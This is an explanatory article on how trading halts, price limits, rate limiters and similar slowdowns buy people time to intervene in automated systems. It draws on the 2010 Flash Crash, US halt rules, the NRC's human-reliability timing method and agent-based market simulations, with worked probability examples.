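# Simulating deliberate slowdowns that give people time to intervene in automated systems

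## What is a deliberate slowdown, and why simulate one?

A deliberate slowdown is a rule that stops, delays or limits an automated process so that people have more time to act. Stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall, websites cap the number of requests they accept, and software companies send an update to a few customers before sending it to everyone else. These rules sacrifice some speed on the assumption that somebody will use the extra seconds or minutes well. Researchers test that assumption mostly in simulation, because the relevant emergencies are rare and nobody can repeat them.

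### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case comes from the US stock market, where prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was about 1.5 per cent below the previous day's close. By 2:42 it was down 3.9 per cent, and by 2:47 it was down 9.16 per cent, according to a chronology from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. That fall was still too small to trigger the market-wide trading halt then in force.

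The selling began in the market for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Staff of the SEC and of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the sequence in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed for 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price, so heavier trading by others made it sell faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found from trading records that the short-term traders who normally absorb such selling never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. By 2:45:28 buy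 orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

In the last part of the fall, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and the final 6 points of that drop took 5 milliseconds, according to an account of the futures trading that the SEC published. The index was a little above 1,000, so the half-second drop was roughly 1 per cent.

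That drop triggered Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market. Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied, the E-mini began to climb shortly afterwards, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

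The five-second pause may have rescued the market. The order of events fits that explanation, but one afternoon is not enough to tell whether the pause caused the recovery or the market would have recovered anyway. The pause also did little for individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and their programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Although the pause lasted ten times as long as the drop that triggered it, few people could work out what had happened and decide what to do in five seconds. It more likely helped other trading programs and the handful of traders who were already watching and ready to buy.

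### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems like this one tightly coupled. Each step follows the last immediately and in a fixed order, with no slack that would let people pause the process to think. A school, by contrast, is loosely coupled, because if the heating fails in one classroom, the teacher can move the class to another without anyone having planned for it. In a chemical plant there is no time to improvise, so Perrow argued that designers of tightly coupled systems have to build in buffers beforehand.

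The 2010 market had several of these tight links. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the falling futures while selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Lower share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level, and those sales pushed prices lower still. No person had to approve any of these steps. Someone at the fund company could in principle have switched off the selling algorithm during the thirteen minutes between 2:32 and 2:45, but nobody could have intervened in the final half-second.

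The CFTC, a US regulator, drew a similar lesson in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013). It argued that safeguards built around human judgment and speed suited trading floors but needed to be reviewed now that machines did the trading.

### Six ways to add slack

Designers in different fields have arrived at a fairly small set of mechanisms.

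| Mechanism | What it does | What it acts on | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt, or circuit breaker | Stops trading for a time, usually after a large price move | The whole process | A lifeguard clears the pool when thunder starts |
| Price limit | Keeps orders within a set distance of a reference price while trading continues | A single step (each order) | A hotel thermostat lets guests move the temperature two degrees either way |
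| Rate limiter | Caps how many requests or actions a system accepts in a given period | Speed | A cash machine pays out only so much per card per day |
| Hold point | Makes the process wait for a person's approval | A single step | A builder may not close a wall until an inspector has seen the wiring |
| Staged release | Introduces a change to a small share of users or machines, then widens it in steps | The number of users exposed | A restaurant chain tries a new dish in two branches |
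| Staged handover of control | Passes control between a machine and a person in steps | The whole process, one part at a time | A learner takes the steering wheel while the instructor keeps the pedals |

The distinctions in the third column are less clear in practice. A price limit blocks individual orders, but if its reference price is an average over the last few minutes, it also limits how fast the price can move. The cash machine's daily limit restricts how much money can be withdrawn, but much of its value comes from giving a cardholder hours to notice a theft.

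Only the hold point and the staged handover need a person in order to work. A halt can begin and expire without anyone looking at a screen, and a rate limiter can run unattended for years. With a halt or a rate limiter, people may or may not use the time bought (the time they have to intervene when there is a slowdown, minus the time they would have had without it).

### The US halt rules

American stock markets now have two main layers of protection, the upper of which covers the whole market. According to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) from the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each occur only once a day, as the SEC explained in a 2021 notice, so after a Level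 1 halt the index can slide from 7 to 13 per cent below the previous close without another market-wide halt.

These halts are rare. They were used on 9 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a summary on the legal news site JD Supra followed. In November 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reported a sell-off in technology shares. That fall made headlines but reached only about half the first threshold.

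The current thresholds would probably have stopped the Flash Crash partway. The Dow's loss grew from 3.9 to 9.16 per cent between 2:42 and 2:47, and if the S&P 500 moved similarly, it passed the 7 per cent threshold during those five minutes. A 15-minute halt from that point would have covered most of the period of the wildest share trades. This inference from the timeline doesn't account for what sellers would have done when trading reopened.

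The lower layer is Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which exchanges adopted after 2010 to deal with violent moves in single stocks. It combines a price limit with a trading halt. Two central data processors take the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes as its reference price and draw a band around it:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The bands are set 5% above and below the reference price for most large companies' shares, and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. Low-priced shares get wider bands, and for many stocks the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower edge, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper edge, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If the quotes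 at the edge are neither fully traded nor withdrawn in that time, the stock's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes, according to the LULD Plan's guide.

Unlike the market-wide halt, this rule fires every day. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee of exchanges that operates the rule, records 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses on an average trading day. Some 89 per cent of limit states did not lead to a pause (derived from the committee's conversion rate of 11.1 per cent), so the short delay usually sufficed and the long one never started. The counts don't show how many of the pauses were false halts, meaning that nothing was wrong when they began. Some may have been, since about 17 per cent of the pauses (also derived) fell in the first fifteen minutes of the day, when the gap between buying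 and selling prices tends to be wide anyway.

A third arrangement is planned for overnight trading. *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026) reports that five exchange operators plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026. The SEC approved price limits for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The limits are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher one. Reaching a limit doesn't trigger an automatic pause, but the home exchange may halt the stock at its discretion, and a stock that it halts stays closed for the rest of the night.

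During the day, a clock starts the pause, but overnight someone at the exchange has to notice the problem and decide whether to pause trading, when few people are trading. A price limit without a halt can also keep a share at a price that no informed buyer would pay, for example when bad news makes it worth 40 per cent less but the band allows a fall of only 20 per cent. Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants at a roundtable raised this worry about limit bands proposed for round-the-clock markets.

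### Why simulate these rules

People usually simulate slowdowns because real ones are rare. An exchange that wants to know whether 7 per cent is a better threshold than 10 for pausing trading has only a few relevant days to study, and those days differ from one another in many ways.

LULD produces more than 10,000 pauses a year, but these examples don't show what would have happened to the same stocks without a pause. Stocks that never reached their bands are a poor comparison because they were calmer to begin with. Researchers also can't rebuild a real trading day from its parts, because they have the record of orders and trades but not the firms' private algorithms. The rule itself may also change how people trade. If traders expect a halt and rush to sell before it arrives (the magnet effect), the rule has already affected prices before the pause begins.

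One alternative to simulation is to try the rule on the live market and adjust it later. The exchanges are doing this for overnight trading. They describe the 20 per cent bands as a first phase and will propose a permanent design once they have collected evidence. This approach is reasonable, but it is slow, exposes real investors to any problems, and provides little evidence about crashes unless one occurs during the trial.

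A simulation lets a researcher compare the same system with and without a slowdown, which isn't possible in a real one. The researcher builds a model market or network, starts it twice from the same state with the same sequence of random numbers, and turns the slowdown on in only one run. Any difference between the runs is then due to the slowdown. However, this shows only how the slowdown affects the model. If the simulated traders behave unrealistically, the result will be precise but won't describe a real market.

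Researchers usually simulate markets with agent-based models, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and the outcome arises from their interaction. One group of traders might buy whatever looks cheap, another might follow trends, and a third might sell everything once its losses reach a limit. The researcher sets these rules but not the price, so a crash can develop from the traders' reactions to one another, much as it did in 2010.

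Queue models suit computer systems and any other setting where work arrives and waits. They mainly need to include how fast requests arrive, how fast the system can handle them, and how many can wait. A server that handles 100 requests a second and receives 120 falls behind by 20 every second, and the model shows when the backlog becomes unmanageable and how long a rate limiter delays that point. The same mathematics applies to approval requests piling up in front of a tired reviewer.

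Most published simulations of both kinds do not simulate a human. They measure how much damage a slowdown prevented, such as how much less prices fell or how many fewer requests failed. Readers usually have to work out from the results how many seconds a person gained.

Human-in-the-loop simulators put a real operator, pilot or driver at a replica of the controls while experimenters stage a failure and time the response. This is the most direct way to measure how long people take to notice a problem, understand it and act. It is also expensive, so the groups tend to be small. Unlike an operator six hours into a quiet night shift, the volunteers know that they are in an experiment and that something is probably about to go wrong, so they may well respond faster than operators would in a real failure.

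## How is the human time bought by a slowdown calculated?

The calculation compares the time available for intervention with the time required. The available time runs from the first usable warning until intervention can no longer prevent the harm. The required time is how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. A slowdown lengthens the available time, but it makes a difference only when someone who would have acted too late can now act in time.

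Reactor operators face the same comparison, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published a method for making it. In NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), its staff start a timeline when the emergency begins, for example when a reactor shuts itself down. They estimate when the operators' action would come too late to help, then subtract the time that passes before the operators acknowledge the warning:

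Available time = time until the harm is irreversible − time until the operators acknowledge the warning

If a tank will run dry 130 seconds after a leak starts, and the operators acknowledge the alarm after 30 seconds, they have 100 seconds. A simulation can produce this figure twice, once with the slowdown and once without it:

Time bought = available time with the slowdown − available time without it

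The required time ends when the action has worked, which may be long after an operator starts it. If operators have to cool a reactor until its pressure falls below a certain level, the NRC counts the full cooling time.

### Raw delay and usable time

A halt can give people less usable time than its full length, because they can't act until the system has detected the problem, alerted someone and handed that person control. Suppose these steps take 60 seconds, and the harm would become irreversible 40 seconds after the problem starts. Without a halt, the person gets control too late to act. An immediate 5-minute halt delays the harm to 340 seconds, which gives the person 280 seconds to act, 20 fewer than the length of the halt. A 15-second halt would give them none, because the harm would become irreversible at 55 seconds, before they had control.

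Analysts can count the time people take to notice an alarm either as a delay before the available time starts or as part of the response time. The NRC timeline treats it as a delay, but a response time that researchers measure from the sound of the alarm already includes it. An analyst who subtracts it twice overstates how long people take to respond.

The slowdown also has to begin before the harm is done. If the harm would happen after 100 seconds, a halt that starts at 90 seconds still adds its full length to the time people have to intervene, but one that starts at 101 seconds adds none.

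### The chance of acting in time

The time people need to intervene is hard to estimate. *Emergency planning & response performance modeling*, a set of slides on pipeline leaks, includes a typical conversation in which a risk analyst asks how long it takes to shut down a pipeline. The operator replies, "I can't say. It depends." The time varies with where the leak is, whether the staff detect it before the monitoring software does, and whether another critical task is distracting them.

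A single estimate hides this variation. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, recommend using the full range of required and available times, because a single figure can mask the risk from differences among crews. (Some nuclear rules avoid the estimate by assuming that operators do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes.)

For the required time, NRC recommends a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Most crews finish near the median, and a few take far longer. If the available time is a fixed number, the chance of acting in time is:

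Chance = Φ(ln(available time ÷ median required time) ÷ σ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, σ (sigma) measures how much the required time varies, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

In this example, which uses invented inputs, the harm becomes irreversible 100 seconds after the warning reaches someone who can act. The median required time is 300 seconds and sigma is 0.6, so half of all responses take more than 5 minutes and one in twenty takes more than about 13 minutes. With no halt, the number in brackets is ln(100 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.6, or about −1.83, and the chance of acting in time is about 3 per cent.

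A 5-minute halt that stops the harmful process completely raises the available time to 400 seconds and the chance to 68 per cent. A 15-minute halt raises them to 1,000 seconds and 98 per cent. A 5-second pause, the length the futures market used in the Flash Crash, would raise the chance only from 3.4 to 4.0 per cent.

These results are sensitive to sigma. The NRC gives a sigma of 0.28 for actions inside a control room, based on recorded completion times. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes later analyses with more data, in which completion times varied widely for actions that take less than about 20 minutes. In some records, the 95th percentile was six times the median, which corresponds to a sigma of about 1.09. The table keeps the median at 300 seconds and changes only sigma. All the percentages come from the formula.

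| Sigma | 95th percentile ÷ median | No halt | 5-minute halt | 15-minute halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.6 | under 0.1% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 3% | 68% | 98% |
| 1.09 | 6 | 16% | 60% | 87% |

With the widest spread, the 15-minute halt fails about one time in eight. A designer who knew only the median would never see this.

Using the mean is no safer. In the example with a sigma of 0.6, the mean required time is 359 seconds, and if a design provides exactly that, 38 per cent of responses come too late. Driver response times have the same long tail, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that time budgets based on the mean underestimate what slower drivers need.

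The available time is uncertain too, since nobody knows exactly when a price fall or a leak will pass the point of no return. The full NRC calculation therefore averages the chance that the required time exceeds the available time over every possible available time, weighted by how likely each one is. According to the guidance, using a single value understates the risk.

In the example, suppose that the available time with a 15-minute halt is also lognormal, with a median of 1,000 seconds and a sigma of 0.5. This variation raises the chance of being too late from about 2 to 6 per cent. When there is usually too little time, variation helps, because the harm sometimes arrives later than usual. With a median of 100 seconds and the same sigma, it raises the chance of success from 3 to 8 per cent.

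Good data on this uncertainty is scarce, and Chang accepts fixed values for now in conventional risk assessments. One difficulty is that operators change the available time while they work. For instance, adjusting the flow of water into a steam generator changes how soon the water reaches a dangerous level.

NRC calculates the chance that people respond too late separately from the chance that they respond wrongly. If 2 per cent of responses are too late and 5 per cent of the rest are wrong, about 7 per cent fail. A slowdown could also reduce the share of wrong responses by taking pressure off people, but a calculation based on time alone misses that benefit. Such a calculation also assumes that people take as long to respond with the slowdown as without it, whereas Liang and colleagues report that drivers tend to take longer when they have more time.

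### Stopping the clock and stopping the cause

The 68 and 98 per cent in the example depend on the strong assumption that the harmful process makes no progress during the halt. If it continues at half speed instead, the remaining 100 seconds become 200, and the chance of acting in time is about 25 per cent. A 15-minute halt gives the same chance as a 5-minute one, because in both cases the harm occurs after 200 seconds, while the halt is still in force.

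If the process runs at a fraction r of its normal speed during the halt, there is a ceiling on what any halt can buy:

Maximum time bought = available time without the halt × (1 ÷ r − 1)

The next table applies this to the same example. Again, all the figures are derived.

| Speed of the harmful process during the halt | Chance with a 5-minute halt | Chance with a 15-minute halt | Most time any halt can buy |
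|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 68% | 98% | No ceiling |
| One-tenth | 64% | 97% | 900 seconds |
| Half | 25% | 25% | 100 seconds |
| Full | 3% | 3% | Nothing |

A designer choosing between a longer halt and a more complete one should find out how much of the process the halt stops. A halt in one market does little if the same selling continues in another, and blocking new requests to a server doesn't repair a failing disk.

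Even a complete halt may only pause a process, which then resumes from where it was. Such a halt is useful only if somebody intervenes before it ends. In the Flash Crash, a long halt at 2:45 would have stopped the mutual fund company's algorithm from selling, but the algorithm would still have had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading reopened.

Other causes fade while people wait. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated this in a market of 1,000 computerised traders. For a fixed period, some orders turned into mistaken sales, which pushed the price down and set off panic selling. During a trading halt, nobody could place or cancel an order, but the time set for mistaken and panic selling continued to pass. From a starting level of about 10,000, the price fell by an average of 315 points when a move of 100 points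 within 10,000 time steps triggered a halt, compared with 2,054 points when the trigger was too loose to have any effect.

The halt in that simulation worked because it outlasted the cause of the problem. Nobody intervened, so the time it gave people had no effect on the result. The finding applies to a burst of mistaken orders that will end by itself, but a halt cannot be expected to work the same way against a seller with a fixed amount left to sell.

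A halt therefore helps only to the extent that it stops the cause, lets it fade, or keeps it unchanged long enough for someone to deal with it.

### What the delay costs

People pay for a slowdown whenever it triggers, including when nothing was wrong. A simple account has three parts:

Daily cost = (false halts per day × minutes per halt × cost of a minute's delay) + cost of work refused + cost of slower recovery

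US markets had about 43 single-stock pauses on an average trading day in 2025. At five minutes each, they add up to roughly 215 stock-minutes. If all the pauses in the first 15 minutes of trading were false halts, which is only a guess, they would account for about 37 of those stock-minutes.

Recovery can take much longer than the halt. A server that can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80 would build up a backlog of 24,000 requests during a 5-minute halt. Afterwards it would have room for only 20 extra requests a second, so clearing the backlog would take another 20 minutes. If it normally received 95 requests a second, clearing the backlog would take 95 minutes. The operator could recover at once by refusing the waiting requests, but then at least 24,000 would fail. An analyst should count each request as either refused or delayed, not both.

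Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how rare emergencies are. Suppose a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 days and the rule produces one false halt a day. In the illustrative example, a complete 5-minute halt raises the chance of acting in time by 65 percentage points. Ignoring refused work and slow recovery, the halt is worthwhile if the harm would be worse than about 7,700 minutes of delay, or a little over five days. Extending the halt to 15 minutes adds another 29 points, but the extra ten minutes are worthwhile only if the harm would be worse than about 34,000 minutes of delay. The early minutes help most here because most people finish during them.

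### Where to set the trigger

A lower threshold catches more emergencies and catches them earlier, but it also causes more false halts. The next table shows this trade-off for an imaginary stock. Its ordinary five-minute price changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. In a real emergency, the price falls by an average of 4 per cent over five minutes, with the same standard deviation. The trading day has 78 five-minute periods.

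| Fall that triggers a halt | False halts | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nearly two a day | 2% |
| 3% | One every nine or ten trading days | 16% |
| 4% | One every 400 trading days | 50% |

The best row depends on how much harm a false halt and a missed emergency would each do. Real prices also make large moves more often than a bell curve implies, so a 4 per cent threshold would produce more false halts than the table suggests. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how an attacker could create a shock for AI traders with fake news or trades in a thin market. Such a shock could also trigger a halt, so some false halts may be deliberate.

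A threshold usually has a time window as well as a size. Mizuta and Yagi found that the halt missed most or all of the fall when the trigger required a faster drop than the one under way. A trigger of 500 points within 5,000 steps left an average fall of 2,038 points, almost as large as with no rule. Lengthening the window to 10,000 steps roughly halved the fall, to 1,061 points.

The researchers measured only the depth of the fall, and on that measure the tightest triggers looked best, with average falls as small as 22 points. They didn't count false halts or the time that traders spent unable to trade, so the results can't identify the best threshold. Any study that measures only the damage avoided will tend to favour rules that interrupt everything.

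### Running the comparison

Giving the runs with and without a halt the same random numbers makes the difference between them less noisy. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the standard formula for the uncertainty in the average difference across M pairs of runs:

Variance of the average difference = (variance with the rule + variance without it − 2 × covariance) ÷ M

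The covariance measures how much the two runs in a pair rise and fall together. If the runs are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, this formula implies that researchers need a tenth as many pairs as they would with independent runs.

Starting both runs from the same seed, the number that fixes the random sequence, often doesn't achieve this. Suppose the tenth random number decides whether Alice's simulated trader buys, and the eleventh decides for Bob's. If a halt makes the program skip Alice's turn, Bob's trader gets the tenth number. From then on, every trader may behave differently just because the random numbers have shifted. Averages over many runs are still valid, but the difference between two paired runs no longer measures the halt's effect in that particular emergency.

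As a remedy, Buffalo and colleagues propose tying each random number to an event, such as "Bob's decision at step 500", rather than to its place in the queue. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, took a related approach in disease models, using a separate stream of random numbers for each type of decision. For some applications, they needed less than a tenth as many runs to reach the same precision. Although markets differ from epidemics, simulating them poses the same programming problem.

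The researcher still has to decide which events count as the same. If Bob would have traded at 2:46 and a halt delays him until 2:51, his later decision could keep the original random number or receive a new one. Keeping the number assumes that the halt only postponed his decision, while drawing a new one treats the later decision as a separate event. Either can be reasonable, so the researcher should state which was used. Adding a halt of zero length is a useful check because it shouldn't change any result. If it does, the random numbers are no longer matched to the same events in both runs.

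A study also needs enough repetitions to show rare failures. Mizuta and Yagi ran each of their 35 settings 100 times, using the same random numbers across settings and new ones for each repetition. That is a sensible way to estimate an average fall, but 100 repetitions would be too few to study the 15-minute halt in the illustrative example, which fails about 2 per cent of the time. About one in ten batches of 100 would contain no failures. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of the failure rate would be about 0.15 percentage points.

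If a simulation reports only price falls or hours of downtime, readers who want to calculate the time bought have to choose a point of no return, such as a 10 per cent price fall, and find when each run crosses it. Some runs with the slowdown never cross it. The time bought in those runs is at least as long as the rest of the simulation, and leaving them out would make the slowdown look less effective than it is. This method can't always give a time in seconds, because some models, such as Mizuta and Yagi's, advance time by one step per order and their results don't convert directly.

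Adding a simulated person is simple in principle. For each pair of runs, the program draws one value for the time the person needs to respond and checks whether it fits within the time available in each run. Using the same value in both runs keeps the comparison fair. The results should include the mean, the median and the slowest 5 per cent of responses.

In *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution*, Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 years of equipment failures in a small electricity network, drawing a random response time for the operator after each failure. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and found that slower operators lengthened the outages. However, they drew the response times from an ordinary bell curve, which has no long tail of slow responses, and they set no deadline after which the operator's help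 would be useless.

NRC staff also used a bell curve when they applied their method to a confined-space scenario with only 60 seconds available. Better inputs may come from studies such as *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025), which examines how long operators take to complete the small steps that make up a task. A simulation could combine those steps into a whole response and show which one takes up most of the time a slowdown provides.

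## How well do trading halts work in simulated markets?

Simulated trading halts work well when they start before the price has fallen far and when the cause of the fall fades by itself. Halts that start after a collapse mostly prolong it. The simulations differ widely in what causes the crash and how the traders respond.

### How to build an artificial market

Most models of crashes start with an order book, the exchange's list of offers waiting to be matched. Suppose traders are waiting to buy 100 shares at $99 and another 100 at $98, while the cheapest seller wants $101. The $2 gap between the best offers is the bid-ask spread. If somebody sells 150 shares at whatever price is available, they fill all the orders at $99 and half of those at $98. A large enough sale empties the buying side of the book, and the price drops until new buyers arrive. Simpler models skip the book and calculate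 the price from total supply and demand. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, argue that these simpler models can be enough to study broad price movements, but that studying flash crashes requires modeling the order book.

The researcher then adds traders. Fundamentalists, who buy when the price is below what they think the share is worth and sell when it is above, tend to pull the price back towards the share's fair value. Trend followers tend to push it further in the direction it is already moving. Most models also include some random trading.

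Finally, the simulation has to include a market disruption. The researcher can impose one, such as a long spell of mistaken sales or a single enormous order. In some models, the traders' reactions to one another are enough to cause a crash without an outside shock.

Before testing a rule, researchers usually check that their simulated market, when calm, resembles real ones. Large price moves should be more common than a bell curve implies, and turbulent periods should cluster together. This is a fairly weak test, because a model can pass it and still crash in a way that no real market would. Choi and Choi complain that the field has long confused fitting a model to data with testing whether the model is right.

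General-purpose market simulators haven't been very useful for studying halts. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five earlier simulators and found that none supported exchange rules such as price limits or opening auctions. The paper's own simulator supports both and can closely reproduce order data from Chinese exchanges. The main studies of halts are older and use smaller, purpose-built models.

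### Halts and price limits against mistaken orders

Mizuta and Yagi built their market to compare a trading halt with a price limit on equal terms. Its 1,000 traders take turns to place an order for one share, and each forecasts the return on the share before ordering:

Expected return = (w₁ × ln(fair price ÷ current price) + w₂ × ln(current price ÷ past price) + w₃ × noise) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The first term is the fundamentalist part, and the second is the trend-following part. Each trader draws the three weights at random at the start and keeps them. The trend weight can be as high as 10 and the other two no higher than 1, so most of these traders mainly follow trends. The trader picks an order price at random within 1,000 points of the price they expect, and buys if the order price is below the expected price or sells if it is above. Unfilled orders expire after 10,000 steps.

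The fair price stays at 10,000 throughout. Between steps 30,000 and 60,000, each order has a 15 per cent chance of turning into a sale at the best price any buyer is offering, which makes about 4,500 mistaken sales if nothing interrupts trading (derived). Once the price is between 1,000 and 3,000 points below a trader's own estimate of the fair price, that trader also starts to panic. At first, 35 per cent of the trader's orders become forced sales, but this share falls to zero as the trader works out that the company is worth as much as before. With no rule in place, the price kept falling for about 12,000 steps after the last mistaken order and bottomed out 2,054 points down on average.

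The price limit and the trading halt both compare the current price with the price a set number of steps earlier. Under the price limit, the exchange moves any sell order below the permitted range up to its lower edge, and trading continues. The halt stops all trading for a while once the price leaves the range. Mizuta and Yagi tried seven ranges and five time windows.

A rule can restrain a fall only if the fall is fast enough to break it:

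Permitted price move ÷ time window < speed of the fall

The price fell by about 0.052 points per step, or 520 points in 10,000 steps. A rule that permits a move of 100 points in 10,000 steps therefore takes effect early, one that permits 500 points only just takes effect, and one that permits 1,000 points never does. At the same average speed, the price falls only 52 points in a 1,000-step window, which is too little to trigger even a 100-point limit. The table gives the measured average fall for some of the settings.

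| Permitted move and window | Move ÷ window | Fall with price limit | Fall with halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points in 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 315 | 315 |
| 100 points in 5,000 steps | 0.02 | 612 | 520 |
| 100 points in 2,000 steps | 0.05 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 100 points in 1,000 steps | 0.10 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 200 points in 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 2,194 | 1,954 |
| 500 points in 10,000 steps | 0.05 | 1,419 | 1,061 |
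| 1,000 points in 10,000 steps | 0.10 | 2,054 | 2,054 |

The condition is a useful guide, but the results in the table don't follow it exactly. With a limit of 100 points in 1,000 steps, the halt reduced the fall by about 40 per cent even though the price fell, on average, only half as fast as the condition requires. This is probably because the price fell unevenly, and some short bursts were fast enough to trigger a halt. A loose limit could also do harm. With a limit of 200 points in 1,000 steps, the price fell further than with no rule.

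Mizuta and Yagi traced much of the price limit's weakness to leftover sell orders. Suppose the limit is 9,880 and many traders want to sell for less. The exchange moves all their orders to 9,880. As the price drifts down, the limit drops to 9,860 and a second batch collects there, while the first batch stays in the book until it expires. Buyers then have to work through the accumulated sell orders before the price can rise again. This happens when the window is shorter than the 10,000 steps that an order lasts, because the limit moves before the old orders expire.

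The wall was easy to see in one example run with a range of 20 points and a window of 2,000 steps. When the mistaken orders stopped, traders were offering 1,255 shares in the 100 points just above the market price and bidding for 348 in the 100 points just below it. Under the halt, traders offered at most 250 shares in the 100 points just above the price.

To test this explanation, the researchers added a version of the price limit that cancels the offending orders, so that no wall can form. With the 20-point range and 2,000-step window, the halt's advantage shrank from 95 points to 3. But with a 100-point range and 1,000-step window, it shrank only from 778 to 418, and with a 500-point range and 20,000-step window it barely changed, from 403 to 392. The wall therefore can't fully explain the halt's advantage. Another likely reason is that a halt stops the mistaken orders altogether, whereas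 a price limit lets them continue inside the permitted range.

A halt does not extend the period of mistaken orders, so each halted step prevents 0.15 mistaken sales on average. Halting trading for 10,000 of the 30,000 steps would reduce the expected number of mistaken sales from 4,500 to 3,000 (both figures are derived).

These results allow a rough estimate of how much time the halt added. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible when the price has fallen by 1,000 points, or 10 per cent. Without a halt, the price falls by 0.052 points per step and reaches that level about 19,000 steps after the errors begin. With a halt triggered by 100 points in 10,000 steps, the average lowest price was only 315 points down, so a typical run never reached that level before the simulation ended. The halt therefore added at least 100,000 steps. If orders arrived at 100 a second, which is an invented rate,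 people would have had about three minutes without the halt and at least 17 minutes more with it. All these times are derived, and they measure how long the harm was delayed in a market where nobody was trying to intervene.

Mizuta and Yagi caution that the halt's advantage over the price limit applies only to mistaken orders in a single share. Index-wide halts may work differently. In *Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach*, Dong, Li and colleagues simulated a market of several shares and found that halts became more frequent as the threshold tightened and as traders paid more attention to the index.

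### Halting before or after the price drops

*Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) simulates a market in which crashes arise without any mistaken orders. The simulation runs in one-minute trading sessions. Slow traders act at regular intervals and switch between following fundamentals and following trends, depending on which has been more profitable. Each fast trader acts only when the last price change was larger than its own threshold. Fast traders place their orders after the slow traders, can calculate what trades would result, and withdraw any order that would lose money.

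Jacob Leal and Napoletano counted a flash crash whenever the price dropped by at least 5 per cent and recovered within 30 minutes. Each of their 50 runs lasted 1,200 minutes, about three US trading days. Runs with fast traders had an average of 4.6 crashes, each lasting about 7 minutes. Runs with only slow traders had none, and their volatility (the usual size of price swings) was 0.002 instead of 0.016. The simulated market with fast traders crashed more than once a day, so it is far more fragile than a real one. The frequent crashes make the rules easy to compare, but the crash counts are not forecasts for real markets.

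Fast traders cause these crashes through the way they price their orders. A slow trader sets a price near that of the last trade, which tends to fill the gap between the best offers to buy and sell. A fast trader prices a buy order slightly above the lowest offer to sell, or a sell order slightly below the highest offer to buy, which uses up waiting orders and widens the gap. About 11 per cent of fast traders' sell orders trade against a waiting order in normal times, compared with 83 per cent during a crash. About 1 per cent of their buy orders do so during a crash. Each fast trader chooses at random whether to buy or sell, but sometimes most active ones happen to sell at once.

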